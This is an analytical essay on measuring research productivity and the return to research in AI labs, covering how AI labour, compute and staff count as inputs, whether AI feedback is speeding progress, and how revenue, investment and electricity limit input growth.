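An analyst who counts AI labour as an input finds that research productivity never rose above its year 1 level, and attributes the lab's faster progress to a fourfold increase in research effort. An analyst who counts only people and outside resources finds that inputs stayed constant and productivity rose fourfold. The two agree about what happened at the lab, including the take-off in progress, but disagree about whether AI research became more productive.

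AI labour can grow because the lab runs its models on more chips or because the models get better. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two by writing effective AI labour as

K × C^γ

where K is research inference, C is the models' capability and γ measures how much better models are worth compared with more computing. With C defined as e raised to the power of the ECI score, older studies imply a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. A gain of 10 ECI points would then be worth between 4.5 and 20 times as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this estimate is out of date and combines studies of different tasks.

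To judge whether an acceleration sustains itself, extra chips should count as an input but better models should not, because a lab has to buy chips from outside, while its own research produces the better models. Research effort, as defined here, therefore includes research inference measured by the computing power it uses. If the lab in the table had used the same chips for its agents every year and only the models had improved, research effort would be constant and the rise in productivity would be real feedback. If it had instead obtained the extra AI labour by running an unchanged model on more chips each year, there would be no feedback from capability.

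Analysts who estimate research inputs from spending must choose which price to use as a deflator. Dividing inference spending by the price of an hour on a chip gives the amount of computing. Dividing it by the price of a fixed level of AI performance, which falls much faster, gives something closer to the amount of AI labour, and this figure already includes improvements in models. An analyst who used the second price and then credited better models with higher productivity would count the same gain twice.

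The choice made little difference in the years before AI agents. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They considered this safe through 2023 but borderline for 2024, so they also ran their analysis without 2024. The same assumption would not be reasonable for 2026.

### What labs could publish

AI companies could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. In a research note on the paper, METR staff say that labs released a lot of useful data on AI's role in research during 2026, but that many more facts would help. Cunningham and colleagues' main requests about inputs are as follows.

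| Quantity | Weakness of the public data | Request to labs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts don't separate researchers from others | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Experimental compute | Its share of all R&D spending is unknown | Spending by research area over time |
| Research inference | No spending data | Spending by research area over time |
| Total R&D spending | No series over time | Annual totals with a price index built by the lab |
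| Training compute | Estimates since 2024 are uncertain | Compute used for each new model, including post-training |

Going public doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed enough for Epoch AI to divide their spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of the company's 2025 projections and could not separate out staff costs.

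Cunningham and colleagues also propose ways to measure elasticities without assuming that labs minimise their costs. A lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

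Suppose managers say that doubling researchers would produce 20 per cent more progress, and doubling compute 40 per cent more. These answers imply elasticities of 0.26 and 0.49, so compute should have nearly twice the weight of staff. If the two inputs contributed independently, doubling both would produce 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 times as much progress. If managers expected much more than that from doubling both, it would mean that each input is more productive when the other also grows, and that adding only one would bring diminishing gains. Managers may guess badly, but their answers would at least provide a check on the weights, which are now based on spending alone.

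## Progress per unit of research input

With research effort combined into one quantity, analysts can compare it with the progress it produces. They use two ratios with similar names:

research productivity = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / amount of research effort

return to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Research productivity measures how much progress each unit of effort produces. The return to research measures how many times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. Research productivity can fall while the return to research stays the same.

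Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI before coding agents became common. Each then has a logarithmic growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, per year.

| Year | Research effort | Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate | Research productivity | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 |
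| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 1.10 | 0.04 | 1 |

Progress in algorithmic efficiency looks steady on a logarithmic chart, but the lab needs three times as much effort each year to sustain the same growth rate. Research productivity therefore falls to a third each year, or by 96 per cent over three years. The return stays at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, meaning that every doubling of effort still doubles efficiency. An analyst could truthfully report either the fall in productivity or the constant return.

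### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) and rejected it in nearly every field they examined.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth rate, about 35 per cent a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the relevant R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate of chip density didn't change, research productivity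 fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. The final version of the paper, published in 2020, also reports that the number of researchers rose more than 18-fold.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the US economy by the growth of total factor productivity. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed by a factor of less than two, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. It halves about every 13 years, which means the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

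The decline was sometimes interrupted. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Research productivity in the US economy also rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s before falling again. Someone with data from only the periods of increase might have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find. A few years of rising research productivity in AI would be equally weak evidence of a lasting change.

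Whether ideas are getting "harder" to find also depends on the unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. Chips became about 32 million times as dense over 25 doublings, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this point. They define an idea as a constant percentage improvement, and remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. In the example of the lab that triples everything, the absolute gain in efficiency per unit of effort stays constant while the percentage gain falls.

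In their figures, research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole (6.8 per cent a year against 5.3), although chips improved far more quickly. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by 35 per cent, so the return to research was 5, compared with only about 0.3 for the whole economy. Chip research had much weaker diminishing returns, but companies expanded it so quickly that each researcher's contribution to the growth rate still shrank.

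### Deriving the return to research

The return is useful because it measures how strongly diminishing returns hold back progress. Since the 1990s, economists have often described research with this law of motion:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery at a given moment. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further percentage improvements get harder as A rises. If β is 0, they don't get harder, and constant research effort produces exponential growth in A.

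Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Taking logarithms and following them over time shows how this growth rate itself changes:

growth rate of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

The first term is the boost from growing research effort, and the second is the drag from ideas becoming harder to find. On a steady path g_A is constant, so the two terms must be equal, which means that

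g_A / g_R = λ / β

Analysts can therefore use the growth rates of efficiency and effort to estimate the ratio between λ and β, but not the value of either exponent. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.5.

More data may not help much if research inputs and productivity rise together. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a correlation of 0.974 between the two in the US data that Bloom and colleagues had used. This makes the 67 years of data equivalent to about three for separating λ from β.

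### When growth rates change

The formula fails when growth is speeding up or slowing down. If growth is speeding up, the boost from effort exceeds the drag, so g_A / g_R is lower than λ / β, and if growth is slowing down, g_A / g_R is higher. Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula reasonable for the steady progress of the past, but don't expect it to hold if AI feedback changes the pace.

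Suppose a lab has a true return of 1, with λ and β both equal to 1, and has long been tripling its research effort every year. It then increases its effort ninefold a year for two years before going back to tripling. The last column shows the same lab if its results take a year to appear.

| Year | Growth in effort | Growth in efficiency | Measured return | Measured return with a one-year delay |
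|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 3× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9× | 5× | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9× | 8.2× | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3× | 5.0× | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 3× | 3.4× | 1.11 | 1.46 |

The measured return falls when the lab expands, because efficiency takes time to catch up. It then jumps to nearly double its original level in year 3, when growth in effort drops back but the much larger research staff is still producing rapid gains. An analyst who began measuring in year 1 would see the return almost quadruple in two years, although the research process had not changed.

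AI has long delays of this kind. A lab may hire people months before they produce anything, and a new method improves the best models only after the lab uses it in a large training run. According to gw's account of OpenAI's pretraining, two years of research reached the company's models at about the same time in early 2026. If that is right, dividing 2026's progress by that year's growth in effort would attribute three years of work to one year's researchers.

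A delay between effort and results also distorts measured research productivity when growth is steady. If effort triples every year and results take a year, dividing today's growth by today's effort gives only a third of the correct figure. The figure is too low by the same factor every year, so the trend doesn't change.

Forethought avoids part of the problem by comparing doublings of software with doublings of cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort so far. In the table's example without a delay, efficiency is exactly proportional to cumulative effort, so this version of the return is 1 every year, even during the expansion. The match is exact only if λ is 1, and the method requires an estimate of all past effort, including academic work from before the labs existed. When spending is changing quickly, it is still better than dividing one year's growth rates.

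### How an explosion can happen while productivity falls

Falling research productivity is often taken as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It would be, if the supply of researchers stayed the same. But suppose that AI does all the research, that its hardware is fixed, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort R then grows in step with A, and the law of motion becomes

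g_A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return, λ/β, is above 1. The table uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, for a return of 1.5, and sets the initial growth rate at 1.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Research effort | Growth rate | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 256 | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |

Each AI researcher's contribution to the growth rate is falling sharply, but the number of researchers is growing fast enough that progress keeps accelerating.

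A return above 1 leads to explosive growth only if the technology can do the research that improves it. Chip research had a return of about 5 without explosive growth, because denser chips did not replace the engineers who designed them and companies had to keep hiring.

The return also indicates how much harder each doubling can become before the feedback loop weakens. In the earlier example, where each AI generation does research twice as fast as the last, the return is 0.63 (ln 2 / ln 3) if each generation needs three times as much research as the last, and 1.7 (ln 2 / ln 1.5) if it needs one and a half times as much.

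Progress can be fast on either side of the threshold. Forethought considers a lab with a return of 0.7 whose first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling would take 63 per cent as long as the one before.

### Estimates from other kinds of software

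Erdil and colleagues estimated the return for several kinds of software. For the four fields below, they combined a published rate of efficiency gains with the number of people publishing in the field. The last column shows what they would have found by just dividing the two growth rates.

| Field | Median estimate | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
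| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic puzzle solvers (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because each estimate rests on a single average rate of progress over several years. The researchers had to assume plausible values for the rest, and they had too little data to check whether the law of motion described these fields at all.

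Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a public platform. They measured effort by the number of tests per day. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. But growth was far from steady, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to the full record, they estimated a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio was almost three times this better estimate and above the threshold of 1, though the better estimate doesn't rule out a return of 1.

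A more basic problem is that the chosen measure of effort may be unrelated to progress. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is 0, meaning that measured research effort had no effect on growth. The Stockfish data did show a link (p = 0.004), but causation could run both ways, because volunteers may contribute more when the program is improving quickly. AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because investors put more money into labs after a breakthrough, so progress can increase effort.

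Later work often reuses these numbers. Forethought's main evidence for a return above 1 is the computer vision estimate. It also cites preliminary Epoch AI results suggesting that the figure for language models was as high or higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25 for software, also based on work by Erdil and colleagues. Agreement between these sources therefore adds little to the original evidence.

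Forethought says the computer vision estimate could be too low or too high for its purpose. The estimate measures how efficiently developers can train models, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently those models run. It also leaves out new abilities that don't appear as savings in compute, which could make each AI researcher more useful and so raise the return.

### The return for language models

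For language models, Cunningham and colleagues combine a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency with threefold growth in research effort. Their return is therefore 1, which is the threshold for a fully automated lab with fixed hardware.

That result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. In the table, effort always grows threefold and only the rate of algorithmic progress varies, based on estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

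| Annual gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.00 |
| 3.5× | Whole training process | 1.14 |
| 10× | Whole training process | 2.10 |

The threefold estimate is uncertain. Forethought gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, or roughly 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, which corresponds to returns between 0.54 and 1.5. Changing the growth of effort from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold has a smaller effect, moving the return only from 1.07 to 0.94. The central value is 1, but the data can't show whether the return to AI research is above or below the threshold of 1.

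Of the figures in the first two rows, the small-scale one might be the better guide for a lab that had stopped scaling up, since many improvements seem to help only in larger training runs.

### What to put in the denominator

Much of the disagreement about the return to research effort comes from differences in how studies measure that effort. A narrow measure usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base. The same progress then appears to have taken a larger increase in effort, which lowers the estimated return.

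The history of computer chips shows how large this effect can be. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen between 8-fold and 352-fold, depending on which spending they counted. The 8-fold figure weights each company's R&D by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, while the 352-fold figure counts only Intel and AMD. Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's R&D in 1971, so its spending grew much faster than the total. With chip density growing 35 per cent a year in both cases, the return is about 7 with the first measure and 2.6 with the second.

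An AI lab's own staff and computing power are a similarly narrow measure of research input. Labs also use ideas from universities and other companies, and language models depend on techniques from computer vision. If outside research has grown more slowly than the labs, including it would raise the estimated return. Including every AI paper would be too broad, since many have no bearing on language models. No existing dataset shows how much of this outside work reached the labs.

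Counting computing power has the opposite effect to counting universities. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a return for OpenAI from growth in its staff, its spending on compute and the efficiency of language models since late 2022. It gave compute a weight of about two thirds. The table shows how Epoch AI's figures change with the definition of effort when the efficiency growth rate is kept at 1.1.

| Measure of effort | Growth rate of effort | Return |
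|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Compute only | 1.30 | 0.85 |

Adding compute as a second input lowers the estimated return from above 1 to just below it. The compute figure is based on dollars spent, so it may be too low. If a unit of computing became 30 per cent cheaper every year, the return with both inputs would be 0.79.

Epoch AI made a second adjustment because better algorithms could supply more AI researchers but not more chips for experiments. If the number of chips stayed fixed and labour contributed a third of research effort, only that third would grow with AI capability. Multiplying the 0.96 estimate by a third gives about 0.3. The same adjustment lowers Epoch AI's other estimates, which used counts of papers and had central values above 1, to less than 1. The right size of the reduction depends on how easily extra AI labour can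 replace experimental compute.

Much of the gap between Epoch AI's adjusted figures and Forethought's central estimate of 1.4 comes from how they treat computing power. Forethought uses the number of researchers as a measure of all research effort. This works if computing power grew at the same rate as staff in the past and would do so again after automation, but it is misleading if the supply of chips stays fixed, because past researchers had more and more computing power to work with. Forethought treats limited compute as a separate obstacle and argues that more efficient experiments could overcome it, while Epoch AI includes the limit in its estimate of the return. The two figures could therefore both describe past research correctly and still give opposite forecasts for an automated lab.

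Progress per dollar can also be confusing to interpret, because better machines increase it even if ideas are as hard to find as before. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that machines or people perform, and calculates how fast a lab can progress on a given budget. In the model, a 1 per cent improvement in machines speeds up progress in the short run by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of research spending. If AI accounts for a tenth of a lab's spending, making it 1 per cent better at its tasks speeds up progress by 0.1 per cent.

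A rise in progress per dollar could come from better AI, cheaper chips, or earlier spending that is only now producing results. To attribute the rise to AI feedback, a lab would have to hold the price and quantity of its other inputs constant and show that better models had produced more progress from the same research budget.

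## What steady progress under rising investment shows

AI companies are unlikely to freeze their research budgets to measure the contribution of better models to progress, so outsiders have to infer it by comparing the rate of progress with the growth in inputs. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that the measured return to research is 1. The table shows how the return changes if one of the two growth rates changes.

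| Growth in research effort | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Measured return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3× a year | Stays at 3× a year | Stays at 1.00 |
| Rises from 3× to 5× | Stays at 3× | Falls to 0.68 |
| Stays at 3× | Rises from 3× to 5× | Rises to 1.46 |
| Falls from 3× to 1.5× | Stays at 3× | Rises to 2.71 |

If AI contributes more and more to AI research, this feedback would raise the measured return on R&D inputs, because counts of staff and chips leave out the research that better models add. But other causes can also raise the return, and it can stay constant even when there is feedback.

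### Steady inputs, steady progress

If both growth rates are constant, rising investment is enough to explain the progress, but AI could still be contributing. Suppose research has become harder, so that tripling staff and computing power every year would now only double algorithmic efficiency. To keep tripling efficiency, the lab would need 5.7 times as much effective research effort each year. If AI provides the rest by multiplying effective effort by a further 1.9 every year, the lab's record looks exactly like that of a lab with a return of 1 and no help from AI. The two records would differ only if AI stopped becoming more useful, in which case the efficiency gains of the lab that relied on it would slow to one doubling a year.

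An exact balance lasting for years would be a coincidence, but estimates of algorithmic progress are so rough that an approximate balance would look just as steady. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the two is below 1, the effects of feedback weaken from one development cycle to the next. Steady progress is therefore evidence that feedback has not become self-amplifying, but it does not rule out weaker feedback.

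A constant amount of help from AI would have the same effect as any other one-time advance, and algorithmic efficiency would then go back to tripling every year. Progress can stay above its old pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

### Faster inputs, steady progress

If inputs speed up but progress does not, feedback is probably weak, since neither the extra inputs nor the better models have sped it up. Delays are the first thing to rule out, because they can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of a lab whose results take a year to appear, the measured return halved in the first year of expansion, although nothing about the research had changed.

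Rising chip rental prices are another possible cause. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting AI chips rose 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30 per cent a year. A lab that doubled its spending on rented chips over those months would have got only 1.54 times as much computing power.

If progress stayed steady for several years while investment rose at constant prices, it would suggest that the difficulty of finding new ideas was growing faster than before, or that some other input was limiting research. This result would be especially informative if research inference accounted for most of the extra input, because it would mean that large numbers of AI agents were adding little.

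### Steady inputs, faster progress

Even without feedback from AI, progress has sped up while growth in inputs did not, which is the pattern that looks most like feedback. The ECI's trend steepened in April 2024. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering work were not conclusively above zero. Help from AI is therefore very unlikely to have caused an acceleration that began ten months earlier.

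A lab can also speed up temporarily by shifting compute to final training runs. These runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A lab with that split could make its next final run five times as large without increasing its total compute, by cutting everything else from 90 per cent of the total to 50. The resulting model might be far above the trend, but the lab couldn't do this again, because another fivefold increase would take 250 per cent of its compute.

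Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, may have been a case of this kind. On the company's own capability index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. He considers an unusually large training run one of the more plausible explanations, along with chance and Anthropic catching up with competitors.

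### Reinforcement learning from a low base

Some people attribute the whole acceleration since 2024 to a longer-lasting shift of this kind. Labs at first used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could multiply that amount many times at little cost. In the table, a hypothetical lab's total training compute grows fourfold every year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1 per cent of it.

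| Year | Total training compute | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share | Growth in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 20× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 25% | 20× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 50% | 8× |
| 4 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 50% | 4× |

If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings a similar gain in capability, progress is fast for two years and then slows down, even though total compute grows at a constant rate. By year 4, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute. In this scenario, the acceleration is temporary and brings forward some future progress.

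The low base is a good explanation for how the acceleration began, but it fits the events of 2026 less well than those of 2024 and 2025. xAI's Grok 4 probably came close to equal spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning in mid-2025, so growth at the leading labs should have begun to slow soon afterwards. But in November 2026, METR's time horizon was still doubling about every four months. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect, also fell much faster in 2026. Labs don't publish how they divide their training compute, so some may have had room to expand reinforcement learning for longer than Grok 4's example suggests.

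### Costlier answers

Progress may also look faster than it is if models use more computing power on each task. This computing power counts as neither training compute nor research effort, so an analyst who ignored it would credit the gains to better research. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Toby Ord, describes his view that the compute scaling behind recent progress will weaken substantially and that users will face lasting costs each time they run a model.

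The cost per task can rise because an AI model does longer tasks or because it costs more for each hour of human work it replaces. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does one-hour tasks for $3 each. If its successor does eight-hour tasks for $24 each, the cost per task is eight times as high, but it is still 3 per cent of what the person would charge. If the successor instead cost $400 for the same eight-hour task, it would be half the price of the person, and one more doubling would remove the saving. Only in the second case has the developer achieved the longer horizon by spending more per hour of human work.

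METR's data look much closer to the $24 case. Leading models have completed tasks near their 50 per cent time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of the human cost, and that share has not trended upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. The 3 per cent figure would be too low if models succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, as they may, but this bias would hide a rising trend only if it had grown over time.

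Epoch AI adds that the models in Ord's comparison were all state of the art when they came out, so the comparison leaves out how quickly the cost of a given capability falls afterwards. Costlier inference may explain part of the jump in scores when reasoning models first appeared, but it doesn't explain the continuing growth of the time horizon.

### Slower inputs, steady progress

If progress continued at the same speed while inputs grew more slowly, that would be stronger evidence of feedback, because rising investment could not explain it. Suppose a lab with a return of 1 has been tripling its research effort every year, and that growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year. A lab's computing power would grow at about this rate if its spending stopped rising and chips kept getting 30 per cent cheaper every year.

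Progress would not slow immediately, because the lab would still have all the staff and chips it had built up. The table applies the law of motion for research with two sets of exponents that both give a return of 1.

| Years since the slowdown | Growth in effort | Growth in efficiency (λ = β = 1) | Growth in efficiency (λ = β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 1 | 1.5× | 2.4× | 2.6× |
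| 2 | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.9× |
| 4 | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.8× |

In both versions, progress eventually slows to 1.5-fold a year. One year of data would show little of this, but the slowdown should be easy to see by year 3 or 4. If efficiency were still tripling every year by then, effective research effort would have to be growing threefold a year. Staff and chips grow only 1.5-fold a year, so the remaining twofold annual growth would have to come from something not counted.

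Better AI models are the obvious candidate, but ideas from other organisations are another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is. A lab that looks self-sufficient might therefore be relying on its competitors' growing budgets.

A high return to research is a less likely explanation. With a return of 2.7, effort growing 1.5-fold a year would triple efficiency annually. But the same return would have produced almost 20-fold progress a year while effort was still tripling, so the return would have to have risen since then.

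The closest real example is the year to early 2026, when models improved without much growth in training compute. But total R&D compute kept growing, so the labs may have used the additional compute to develop better data and methods instead of for larger training runs.

### Investment as part of the loop

Rising investment may explain progress without feedback, but it can also be part of the feedback, because better models bring in the revenue and capital that pay for the next ones.

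*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this process for a whole economy. Some sectors produce goods and services, while others research technologies such as AI software and computer chips. AI takes over a share of the tasks in each sector, so computing power can replace human labour, and the economy can use its output to buy more computing power.

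This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in others, as when better chips help researchers improve software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, state the condition in terms of money: every dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. If each dollar returned 80 cents and the economy reinvested the proceeds, each round of spending would be smaller than the last, and an initial dollar would lead to five dollars of spending overall. If each dollar returned $1.20, the rounds would keep growing.

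By their estimate, AI would have to automate only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector to reach this point, and automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished unusually slowly. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

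These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes that tasks only people can do never become a severe bottleneck, though Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the one before, unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. The figures are therefore a more reliable guide to which loops matter most than to how close the economy is to explosive growth.

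Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also rates the loops that involve hardware as more likely to sustain accelerating progress than software alone. It puts the chance at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These judgements assume that AI has already automated AI research.

Acceleration that depends on buying more chips is still feedback, because improvement in AI causes the increase in inputs, but it is not self-sustaining as defined here.

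### What revenue and investment show so far

The loop can also run through a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would sustain itself, assuming that the company's computing power grows in proportion to its revenue. If we consider only training compute, a 1 per cent increase in that compute must produce a model that raises revenue by more than 1 per cent.

AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold. Even if larger training runs caused all the revenue growth, 1 per cent more compute would have raised revenue by only about 0.7 per cent (ln 3 / ln 5). The same calculation gives a higher figure, 1.8 per cent, for Anthropic, whose revenue grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and whose spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. But some of Anthropic's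 revenue growth came from better methods and some from customers who might otherwise have paid a competitor, so the effect of compute must be smaller than that.

Growth for the industry as a whole also seems to have sped up, but Todd attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's growing share of total revenue. He puts the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can rise in this way even when no company speeds up. For example, if one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

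Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that revenue rose 47 per cent, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold over a year. Annualised revenue then rose about 14 per cent in October, a similar pace, but the company warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply. If the self-improvement loop were gaining strength, growth should have sped up, though a shortage of chips can also hold revenue back.

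Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment finances most of the labs' spending, so the labs' budgets depend on what investors expect future models to earn. This can strengthen the loop, because capital arrives before revenue, but inputs could also shrink if investors lost confidence, even if the models kept improving.

Anthropic depends less on such funding than this suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so customers had in effect paid for most of its spending. Some of the money also goes back to the investors. Ehsan points out that Amazon and Alphabet both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, which makes it hard to know how much cloud demand would exist without their investments.

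The loop still seems weak for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### How long inputs can keep growing

Rapid growth in inputs cannot continue indefinitely. If OpenAI's planned compute spending of about $50 billion in 2026 tripled every year, it would exceed $36 trillion in 2032, more than the entire US economy now produces in a year. The labs could avoid this limit only if AI made the economy grow much faster, which would require the broad economic loop that Davidson and colleagues describe.

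According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all of it for computing capacity. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing at its present rate of fourfold a year, it would reach a total of $451.6 billion in about two years. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but its current commitments are too small to sustain this growth until 2030.

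Electricity may run short before money does. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of chips, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. If this demand tripled every year, it would reach 135 gigawatts in three years, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. More efficient chips would reduce that total.

Local opposition adds to the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of Anthropic's total commitments.

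### A forecast for a slowdown in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Since the horizon and R&D compute had both grown at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

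future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

with all growth rates in logarithms. If compute growth halved, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference: if compute growth halved while staff growth continued, horizon growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The model assumes that a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, but it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling-off is real, a slowdown in compute growth would cause longer delays than the model predicts.

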